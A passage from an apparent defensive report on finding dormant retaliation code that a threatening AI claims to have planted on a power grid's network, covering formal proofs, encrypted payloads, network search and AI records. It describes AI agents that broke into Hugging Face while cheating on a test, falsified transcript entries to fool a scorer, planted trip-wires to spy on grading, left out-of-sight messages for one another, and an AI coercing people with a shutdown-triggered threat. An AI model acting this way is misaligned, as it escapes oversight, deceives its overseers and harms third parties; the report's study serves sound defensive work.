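Brumley and colleagues apply a version of this argument to triggers. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P and erases the disk if P ever finishes. A perfect trigger detector would show whether the second program could ever erase the disk, and therefore whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so a perfect trigger detector is impossible.

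Fred Cohen, who did much of the early research on computer viruses, similarly argued in the 1980s that no virus detector can be right about every program. Given any detector, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if it is classed as harmless, and does nothing if it is classed as a virus, so the detector would be wrong in either case.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more practical problem in a 1984 lecture. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler to secretly add a back door to the program that checks users' passwords. The altered compiler could also make the same change to any new compiler it translated. The back door would not appear in the source code of either program, so nobody could find it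 by reading that code.

Rice's and Cohen's results rule out a method that works on every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program has no trigger. A three-line program that prints the date and stops is a simple example. The results also allow a method that never wrongly clears a program, as long as it is sometimes inconclusive. The grid operator could use such a method, because it can replace software that its engineers can't clear. Thompson's argument also allows proofs that a program has no trigger, but it means that they should be about the machine code.

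### Proofs about particular programs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It used to take experts years, so few companies attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

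The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many varied inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it runs, but Claude had to prove that the test program would behave properly on every input below a size limit. The proof checker Rocq then accepted or rejected each proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process.

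According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. They apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, whereas most people run these libraries on other types of processor.

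Deleting files is neither a crash nor a memory error, so a proof of this kind wouldn't by itself rule out a trigger. OpenNET reports a more relevant proof from the same project, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method of compressing data, matches the published specification. If a proof shows that a component does exactly what its specification requires, the component can't contain a hidden trigger.

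Google DeepMind has since proved more ambitious properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved key security properties of the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the machine code of the unmodified library, so they rule out violations of those properties introduced by a faulty or malicious compiler. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

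#### Who could write the proof

The operator wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. In principle, even the AI that made the threat could write a proof that a program is harmless. The operator's engineers would have to choose the property to be proved and run the checker on their own machines. They would also need to watch for bugs in the checker, since attackers have exploited flaws in other proof software.

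Choosing which property to prove may be the hardest part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. The operator might want a proof that a program never erases a control system, whatever the date or incoming signals. Such a proof would rule out every trigger for that kind of damage, including ones nobody had thought of. But control software has to overwrite files and switch off equipment in normal operation, so the engineers would have to define which of those actions are harmful.

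The assumptions can be restrictive too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. The proof covers a program from start to exit, including the standard code that runs before the program's own. However, it assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. An intruder with control of the machine could break the second assumption by changing the program while it runs.

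Failing to prove that a program is harmless is only weak evidence of a trigger, because the program may be too complicated for a proof. Proofs are therefore most useful for software the operator wants to keep. If engineers find an unfamiliar program that has no reason to be on a control system, they would do better to remove it and look for the trigger in a copy.

### Encrypted payloads

An intruder can encrypt a payload with a key that depends on the target machine. On any other machine, the program derives the wrong key and the payload stays unreadable. Engineers who have the whole program may therefore still be unable to tell what it would do.

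The best-known example is Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky Lab discovered in 2012. It contained an encrypted payload, which the company believed was meant for machines with a specific program installed. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains that Gauss tried to build the decryption key from text it found on the machine, and would run the payload if this worked. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't break the encryption, so they published what they knew and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help.

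A search in early December 2026 found no report that anyone has since succeeded, but it found only accounts from 2012, so the payload's current status is uncertain.

#### Guessing the key

Engineers can try every possible key if there are few enough. Gauss made this slower by requiring each guess to be put through a hash function 10,000 times. A reader commenting on the blog post *On Gauss* (2012) estimated that each guess took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. If the key were a date in a known century, there would be about 36,500 possibilities, and the same computer could try them all in about three minutes.

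A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about ten billion billion years, so engineers would need to find the key or a weakness in the encryption. The Gauss key is easier to guess than a random one because it depends on the names of programs and folders, which people don't choose at random. *On Gauss* predicted that someone would break the encryption by searching through such names with specialised hardware, or by getting lucky.

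The grid operator may have the target machine, which Kaspersky lacked. If the key depends on text stored on a control system, a complete copy of that system contains the text. Engineers should therefore copy the whole machine, not just the suspicious file, before they clean it. They can then run the program on the isolated copy and see whether it unlocks its payload.

#### Why this doesn't suit a dead man's switch

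The AI claims that its code will act when a signal stops. Code can get a key from something it can read, such as a date or the name of a program, but not from a missing signal. To run the payload after 48 hours of silence, the code must be able to get the key from the machine itself or from somewhere else.

Engineers can look for a stored key by tracing how the program would decrypt its payload. If the program would fetch the key over the network, its code has to contain or compute the server's address, and investigators can try to get the key from whoever runs that server. Blocking the address might also keep the payload locked, but engineers should first test on an isolated copy whether a failed connection sets off something else.

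If the engineers find an encrypted payload but no key and no way to fetch one, the AI may have misdescribed the trigger condition. The payload might be set to run on a particular date or a particular machine. It might also be innocent, because legitimate programs contain encrypted data too. Code that would decrypt the data and then run it is more suspicious than the encryption.

### What AI models add

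AI models can now read far more code than human analysts, and much of what they report is correct. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

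These figures can't be compared directly with the 17% false-alarm rate of the Android tool. The reviewers measured what share of the model's reports were wrong, whereas Samhi and Bartel estimated what share of harmless apps their tool flagged. The reviewers' figures also don't measure how many flaws the model missed, which matters more to someone hoping to rule out a trigger.

Unlike most of these flaws, a trigger is deliberate. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) addresses a problem more like finding a trigger. A logic bug makes software break the unwritten rules of how it should work, usually without causing a failure that automated tools would detect. The researchers tested four ways of using AI models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A trigger also breaks an unwritten rule, since a substation's software should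 never erase itself because a distant server has stopped responding. A model that can infer what a program is for might detect code that doesn't serve that purpose.

Models can also help identify code that someone has obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) found that commercial models were generally the best at recognising obfuscated code, and better than traditional code scanners. But recognising such code is easier than working out what it does, and many legitimate companies obfuscate their code to protect it from copying. None of these studies measured how often a model finds a deliberately hidden trigger.

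#### Malware that targets the AI analyst

Attackers have started to put text in malware to try to stop AI models from analysing it. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a target in Ukraine in which the malicious script included a request for help with making a nuclear weapon. The request did nothing when the script ran. According to the security company ESET, it was meant to set off an AI model's safety rules so that the model would stop analysing the rest of the code. Researchers had already found a similar trick in June 2026, in Python packages from the Mini Shai-Hulud family of attacks.

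The trick works best on carelessly built systems. The security company Socket said that it was aimed at tools that give a model the start of a file without clearly marking it as untrusted data. The text can also help a defender somewhat, because ordinary control software has no reason to contain it. The attacker succeeds if the system records a model's refusal to analyse a file as "nothing found", so the operator should treat a refusal as a warning and pass the file to a human or a different model.

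A copy of the threatening AI would also be a poor choice to analyze the program, because some models have used deception to try to prevent the shutdown of other models. Using several models from different developers would reduce the risk of such deception.

Engineers can check a model's report of a trigger by asking for the exact input that sets it off and testing that input on an isolated copy of the program. They have no such test for a report that a program is clean, so they would need a proof that they could check for themselves.

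## How much of a network can investigators search for dormant code?

Engineers can analyse a program only once they have found it. On a network of 20,000 machines, the grid operator's staff could quickly scan most of them for known traces of malware, but they could thoroughly examine only a small share and could barely inspect some of the equipment. They would normally scan every machine they could, then thoroughly examine those that look suspicious or matter most.

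A 2023 exercise shows how such a search can fail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent testers to break into a large federal agency without warning its security staff. Five months later the staff still hadn't noticed, so the testers told them and spent another three months helping them trace the intrusion. CISA (2024) describes in detail what the staff had missed.

### The steps of a search

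A search starts from an inventory, a list of the machines on the network and the software each one should have. Investigators won't scan a machine that isn't on the list. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the security company's investigations of breaches in 2025, warns that attackers can create unmanaged virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on a victim's servers. Staff can find some unlisted machines by checking which addresses appear in network traffic, but not machines that send no traffic during the check. The inventory also has to cover software. The agency in CISA's exercise apparently didn't track what people installed, so its analysts couldn't tell that the testers' programs were out of place.

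The staff can then scan every listed machine for indicators of compromise, as Infinum did. This is fast, but it finds only what someone has already described. When the agency's defenders identified one of the testers' programs, they wrote search rules from it and found several similar programs, but the rules found nothing from the testers' six other toolkits. The grid operator is worse off because it has no sample from which to write a rule.

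Comparing software with known-good copies avoids this problem. The staff calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, for each program file and check it against hashes from the manufacturer or a trusted installation. Any file that doesn't match needs an explanation, even if no researcher has seen it before. On 20,000 machines the list of mismatches could be very long, because companies write their own scripts and run many versions of the same program. Sorting the list by rarity helps, since a file on 20 machines stands out more than one on half of them.

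This comparison can miss code that exists only in memory, as well as harmful instructions stored in a setting or scheduled task rather than a program file. It also fails if the reference copy is bad. If an intruder tampered with a supplier's software before its release, the malicious file would match the official hash.

Logs and traffic records can reveal an intruder whose files look normal, because they record who logged in, which programs ran and which machines communicated. But the agency in the exercise kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. The testers had also changed the dates on their files, and analysts who trusted those dates misjudged when the break-in had happened. The agency's tools even missed an obvious sign of the intrusion, 8 GB of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the testers' implants produced in a single afternoon.

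The most thorough step is imaging, making a complete copy of a machine's disk, memory and, where possible, firmware for specialists to examine. A disk image includes dormant files and often the remains of deleted ones. A memory image can capture code that would vanish when the machine restarts, so engineers should take it before they switch anything off. Imaging is slow and can interrupt work. The agency couldn't take affected servers offline because it had no procedure for doing so without disrupting operations, and a grid operator would find it even harder to take a server that controls substations offline.

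All of this can alert the intruder. Some of the agency's system administrators noticed odd behaviour and investigated it for weeks without telling the security team. The testers watched them search for files and record traffic, then reinstalled their tools under a different path. Other staff discussed the investigation through accounts on the compromised network. An AI that still had access to the grid could watch in the same way, and might move its implants or stop the signal early. The operator's staff should therefore plan the search on separate equipment and store copies of their logs where the AI can't alter them.

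### Equipment that scanners don't reach

Companies usually run security software on their computers and servers, but often can't install it on the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways at the edge of the network. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), these devices have little storage, so investigators may find few traces to confirm a break-in. Attackers have put a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on such devices, where it routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. Mandiant describes a similar blind spot in hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. An intruder in the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to that machine.

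Firmware is even harder to check. Kurmus, Gupta and colleagues note in *On the Feasibility of Data Exfiltration with Storage-Device Backdoors* that hardware backdoors can evade malware detection and survive software updates. Imaging software normally reads a disk through the disk's own firmware, so if an intruder has altered that firmware, the image may not be a true copy. Specialists can sometimes read the firmware directly from the chip and compare it with the manufacturer's version, but they couldn't do this for thousands of machines in a few weeks. An ordinary file is a more likely hiding place, though, because an intruder would probably need different firmware code for each model of disk.

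Most of the industrial controllers that operate substation equipment can't run a scanner, and an engineer who probes one carelessly may disrupt the equipment it controls. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* (2025) describes how the company's software builds an inventory of devices by listening to network traffic, which doesn't disrupt the equipment. The inventory shows which devices exist and which ones communicate, but not what code they hold. To check the code, engineers have to extract a controller's program and compare it with the version they installed.

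Intruders can get close to this equipment. According to CISA (2024), testers in a separate exercise took over a dashboard for industrial systems at a critical infrastructure organisation. But code could also damage a controller from an ordinary server that sends it instructions, and staff can search that server with ordinary tools.

Backups may contain implants too, so restoring from one could reinfect a cleaned machine. Mandiant recommends checking restored systems in an isolated environment before reconnecting them. The staff can scan a backup like any other disk, but it won't show what was in memory at the time.

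The operator also cannot freely search its suppliers' machines, even those permanently connected to its network. CISA's testers used trusted links between organisations to get from the agency they were testing into another one. CISA notes that organisations rarely check such routes, partly because of legal agreements and divided ownership. An implant on a maintenance contractor's computer could wipe the operator's systems without being on any of the 20,000 machines.

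### What gives dormant code away

Investigators often notice malware because it steals data, spreads or contacts whoever controls it. Dormant code may do none of these things for months. SLEEPWALKER, a Windows backdoor that the malware researcher Dominik Reichel described in August 2026, is an extreme example. According to The Hacker News' *New SLEEPWALKER Backdoor Waits for One Crafted Packet* (2026), it contains no network addresses and makes no outgoing connections of its own. A defender watching for connections to suspicious addresses would therefore see nothing. The backdoor monitors the traffic reaching the machine and starts carrying out commands only after it receives one specially crafted packet, a small unit of network data.

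SLEEPWALKER's file is easier to spot than its traffic. The file poses as a Microsoft system library, but it has no digital signature and has to sit in the folder of a product from another company, the security firm ESET. It loads again each time ESET's service starts. Comparing installed files with known-good software should flag such a file even if nobody knows what it does.

Reichel had only one sample of SLEEPWALKER and couldn't establish whether anyone had ever used it. TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* reports that someone had submitted the sample to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, the previous year. The sample shows that someone has built dormant code of this kind, but not how well it hides on a working network.

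J-Magic is better evidence on that point, because researchers found it in use. It infected dozens of companies' remote-access gateways and also waited for a special packet, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New VPN Backdoor* (2025). Rapid7 describes the same approach in BPFdoor, a Linux backdoor that inspects traffic from inside the operating system's core. It opens no connection point for a scanner to find and sends no obvious regular signal.

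These three backdoors wait for a signal to arrive, whereas the AI claims to have code that acts when a signal stops. Such code has to receive the signal, or check for it, at least once every 48 hours. A week of recorded traffic should therefore contain at least three signals for each implant that gets its signal over the network. Engineers could look for a connection that recurs on only a few machines.

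Investigators would have to pick the signal out from a lot of ordinary traffic, since legitimate programs also check for updates or the correct time at regular intervals. CISA's testers disguised some of their traffic as visits to well-known websites. One compromised machine might also pass the signal to the rest, so that only one connection would lead outside the network.

A trigger set to a date needs only the machine's clock and doesn't have to send or receive anything, so engineers can't find it by monitoring traffic. Because the AI may have misstated the trigger's condition, they also need to examine the machines.

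Even a date trigger usually has to survive a restart, so something on the machine must start it again. CISA's testers mainly used scheduled tasks and Windows services for this. The staff can collect these entries from every machine and investigate the rare ones, which is much less work than reading every file. They would still miss code that runs only in memory. Such code lasts until the server restarts, and some industrial servers run for years without restarting.

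### How long intruders stay unseen

Investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. An AI hiding a trigger would be more like a spy than a ransomware gang. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack, and they announced it themselves in 44% of cases.

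These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so they probably understate how long a careful intruder can stay. A long dwell time also makes the investigation harder. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will have no record of how an intruder got in 393 days ago, or of what the intruder did for most of that time.

#### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented example of intruders waiting inside infrastructure is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. China denies involvement. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which CISA issued with the NSA, the FBI and others, concludes that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. The group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached a control system and were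 in a position to move to another.

Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware once inside a network. The hackers log in with stolen passwords, use tools already on the machines, keep their activity to a minimum and delete selected logs. Because they leave few of the usual indicators of compromise, the advisory recommends that defenders look for suspicious actions, such as copying the database that holds an organisation's passwords, clearing a log, or logging in from two distant places within a short time. Some evidence of password theft appears in application logs, which machines tend to keep longer than security logs.

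An AI couldn't rely on this method alone for a retaliation trigger. Volt Typhoon's hackers can leave almost nothing behind because they can log in again later and do the damage by hand. An AI that has been switched off can't log back in, so it has to leave instructions somewhere. Those instructions might just be a scheduled task that runs the machine's own commands, which is another reason to check settings as well as programs.

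#### Littleton

The group's victims included Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. CyberInsider reports that the hackers had access to its network for more than 300 days, starting in February 2023, and that the utility found out only when the FBI alerted it just before Thanksgiving that year. Littleton had installed Dragos' monitoring system in August but hadn't yet fully connected the company's threat-hunting service.

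The investigators knew from the FBI's warning that there was something to find. Dragos' analysts then detected the intruders moving between machines near the industrial equipment, using Windows file sharing and remote desktop connections. According to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article, the separation between Littleton's networks kept the hackers out of the network that ran the industrial equipment. A grid operator with a similar barrier could start by searching the control network, which has fewer machines and more predictable traffic.

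#### How much remains unfound

Experts disagree about how many of Volt Typhoon's footholds are still undiscovered. In mid-2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, said the group had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks, and that the government had equipped companies to hunt for it (The Record, *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*). Early in 2026 Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, said there were compromised sites in the US and other NATO countries that "we will never find". He thought several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but many water utilities would never be able to (The Record, *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). US officials said any count of the victims was probably too low.

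Evidence from October 2026 supports Lee more than Walter, although Lee's company sells the kind of monitoring he says utilities lack. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, had traced the group's operations since late 2023 through a changing series of hijacked routers and other devices. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including energy and water organisations, and warned that the count was incomplete. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, adds that sources named Energy Department facilities among those affected. Walter may have been right about the footholds her agency knew of, but the group was still breaking into networks when she spoke.

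The hackers could assemble a new chain of devices in less than two minutes, and they used each chain for about four hours on average. A defender scanning for the group's known addresses would therefore usually have an outdated list. If an AI changed its addresses as quickly, the grid operator would do better to look for unusual patterns of communication.

### Imaging machines at random

Suppose the quick scans find nothing, and the grid operator's staff decide to image 1,000 of the 20,000 machines, which they choose at random. Each implant has a 5% chance of being on one of those machines. If there are 20 implants, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about

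0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so the staff have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one. If there is only one implant, their chance is 5%. The odds improve as they image more machines:

| Machines imaged | At least one of 20 implants | A single implant | All 20 implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 5% | almost zero |
| 2,800 | 95% | 14% | almost zero |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% | about 1 in a million |
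| 19,000 | over 99.99% | 95% | 36% |
| 19,950 | over 99.99% | 99.75% | 95% |

If a team could image and examine 50 machines a day, 1,000 would take 20 days and 2,800 would take 56.

One confirmed implant would prove that the threat is real, but the staff have to find every implant to remove the threat, and random imaging is a very poor way to do that. For a 95% chance of catching all 20, they would have to image all but about 50 machines on the network. In practice, they would stop sampling after finding one implant and scan every machine for similar code. If the copies differ, this scan could fail as badly as the agency's search rules did.

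The table assumes that imaging never misses an implant on a machine in the sample. Suppose the specialists have only a 50% chance of recognising an implant. If the implants are all different, so that missing one doesn't make the specialists more likely to miss the next, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 1,000 machines drops from 64% to about 40%. If the implants are identical, the specialists will probably recognise either all of them or none, and the chance drops to 32%. Even if the staff imaged all 20,000 machines, there would still be a 50% chance of missing every copy. If the code is in firmware and the staff image only disks and memory, they may have no chance of finding it.

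The staff can improve their odds by focusing on the machines that can reach the control systems. The AI says its code will wipe those systems, so the code is probably on one of these machines. If there are only 2,000 of them, imaging 1,000 would almost certainly hit at least one of 20 implants, and would have a 50% chance of hitting the implant if there was only one. But this search would find nothing if the code was elsewhere, such as on a machine with an unrecorded connection to the control systems. The staff could hedge by imaging 800 machines from the likely group and 200 from the other 18,000. They would still be almost certain to hit one of 20 implants in the likely group, and would have about a 20% chance if all 20 were outside it. If the AI's developer kept records of which machines the AI contacted, the staff could narrow the search much further.

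## What can the AI's own records show?

The grid operator can use records of the AI's activity to narrow the search for a trigger. The AI can only have left code on machines where it, or code it had already planted, was able to write. If the records are complete, the staff can check only those machines.

### From 20,000 machines to a few

The most direct record is the transcript of each run, which contains the model's written reasoning and its tool calls (the commands it sent to other programs). Network logs show which outside addresses it contacted. Login records show which passwords and tokens it used, and what each one allowed it to change. Records of computing time can expose gaps in the other records. If the developer's processors ran the model for 1,000 hours and the transcripts account for only 950, the remaining 50 hours need an explanation.

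If the AI's records show that it could change files on five of the operator's machines, and that those five held working passwords for 40 others, a team that images 50 machines a day could finish all 45 in a day. A random sample of 1,000 machines would take the same team 20 days and might miss every implant.

The records can also show when the AI first had access. A backup made before then can't contain its code, so the staff would know which backups they could safely restore. The records might even show that the AI never had access.

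Most of these records belong to the AI's developer, so the operator needs the developer's help. The operator also needs records of what happened, not a description of what the AI had permission to do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an environment designed to keep them off the public internet, so a diagram of that environment would have shown no route to Hugging Face.

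Even perfect records from the developer would not cover a copy of the AI running on someone else's computers. The developer could check its network logs for signs that the model had been copied out, which should be visible because a large model's files are very big. But if it finds such signs, it can no longer use its own transcripts to rule out the AI having run elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

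Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents attacked it while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. Both companies and several outside groups have since published what they found, which makes the intrusion a good case for judging how much records can establish.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents ran the attack from a third party's computing environment. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that environment and matched them with the platform's logs. If the agents had deleted their logs first, the company would have had only the platform's logs.

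The logs were hard to read because the agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the staff recovered after reproducing the agents' encryption key. The staff needed AI to read so much material, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

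The intrusion also shows how quickly an AI can gain write access to more machines. On 11 July, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several of the company's clusters, or groups of linked servers. The next day they reached 181 devices on its private network, according to noze. If an AI found such a credential on the grid, the operator's list of 45 machines could grow back to thousands.

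### What Hugging Face declared clean

On 16 July Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its platform. It also said its published packages and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) were "verified clean".

The agents had obtained permission to change the company's source code, so whether they had changed it was a serious question. noze reports that reviewers found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated processes that build it, and that the published images and packages matched their expected hashes. The agents had read an internal database but not written to it, and network logs ruled out bulk copying.

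Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these "bounded findings". The agents may have been able to alter a package even though no unauthorised one shipped, and the finding about the database covers only the machines the company examined.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, supports this reading. On 13 July the agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository by submitting a draft change, which made an automated testing system contact an outside address. Their code had therefore run inside the company's systems, although someone closed and deleted the draft before it became part of any product.

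Both companies used their records to identify what to rebuild, but neither relied on records alone to clean its machines. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, and OpenAI began rebuilding an entire cluster of its own, along with a database and storage. The grid operator could also rebuild its 45 machines, for $225,000, if it trusted the list of machines to rebuild.

### What outsiders found later

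The security company HiddenLayer noticed two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) lists 544 objects, of which the researchers retrieved 510. The agents uploaded them in a span of less than nine hours, during a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

The researchers couldn't read a significant part of this material because it was encrypted. The readable part included four different systems for controlling compromised machines and duplicate back doors that the agents had abandoned. The researchers also found that a container image had been changed, but they couldn't determine why. Hugging Face checked its published images, but the changed image may not have been among them.

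A larger find followed in September, after the founders of a start-up called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June and looked for other traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they found a chain of shortened web links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The agents had created almost a million such links. The investigators followed the chains and pieced together more than 80,000 payloads, meaning any code or data the agents had sent.

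Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this set of links, which had stayed public for more than two months. It told the investigators that the payloads were duplicates of ones it already had. If that is right, it had a much better record of what the agents did than of where they had left things. But the company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have for this, and the investigators had not decoded everything they collected.

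Text stored at a web address does nothing until a program fetches and runs it, so the links weren't dormant code. But they show how many places an investigation may have to cover. The agents also used more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service for capturing web requests, according to noze. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four other services. A grid operator has no right to search such services and may not know which ones to ask.

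### Records that nobody put together

OpenAI had evidence of trouble two months before the attack. It reports that by 13 May, agents in training were leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed these notes and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

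The service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and created a user account that would let them return. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

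OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it had ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Its staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. When the companies compared records, they realised they might be looking at the same incident.

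If a victim had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether its agents had been in a particular network, OpenAI might honestly have said no. A grid operator should therefore give little weight to a developer's quick denial. It should send the developer specific traces to look for, such as addresses, account names and times, and ask for the same in return.

The May activity also complicates the choice of a safe backup. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, but OpenAI found that an agent had used someone's exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May and that other agents had created a repository there on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it means that a June backup can't be assumed to predate the agents' activity.

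### Transcripts that agents had falsified

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

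To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Suppose the grid operator's records were also 90% complete, with the gaps falling at random. If the AI had installed 20 implants, the records would almost certainly show at least one installation, but the chance that they showed all 20 would be only

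0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The staff would learn that the threat was real but would not get a full list of the implants. If there were only one implant, they would have a 10% chance of seeing no trace of it. The true chance could be much higher, because an AI has the most reason to remove records of the installation.

The July agents had tried hard to tamper with their records. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls, where the transcript did not show what had happened. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", because a different command had run.

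All the falsified calls the researchers found were small and obvious tests. They thought that if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale, they would have seen intermediate cases, but they couldn't rule out large-scale falsification. They also found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript by 13 July. But agents gained much greater control of OpenAI's systems over the following week, and OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July.

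An agent would have to take steps visible in its transcript before it could falsify anything. Investigators who find those steps should distrust the rest of the transcript and turn to records the agent couldn't reach. For example, a network log on a separate machine would show a connection to a substation even if the transcript didn't.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it routine diagnostics, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident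 they would have noticed if it had lied.

### Did anyone find a retaliation trigger?

None of these investigations lists a retaliation trigger among its main findings. The agents were trying to pass a test, and planting a trigger wouldn't have helped. They also seem to have avoided some kinds of damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents always used a setting that only simulates the result when they sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems.

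Some agents left code that acted after they had stopped running. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues describe "trip-wires", scripts that waited for the scorer to open a certain file and then reported to the message board. The researchers counted 351 messages related to these trip-wires. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which helped later agents aim their scripts better.

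These scripts sent information and were not meant to do damage, although a faulty one could have interrupted the scoring. They show that agents can already set code to wait for a condition and then run without further action from the agents. The researchers could trace the idea through the records from the agent that proposed it to the ones that tried it, so records can reveal such code.

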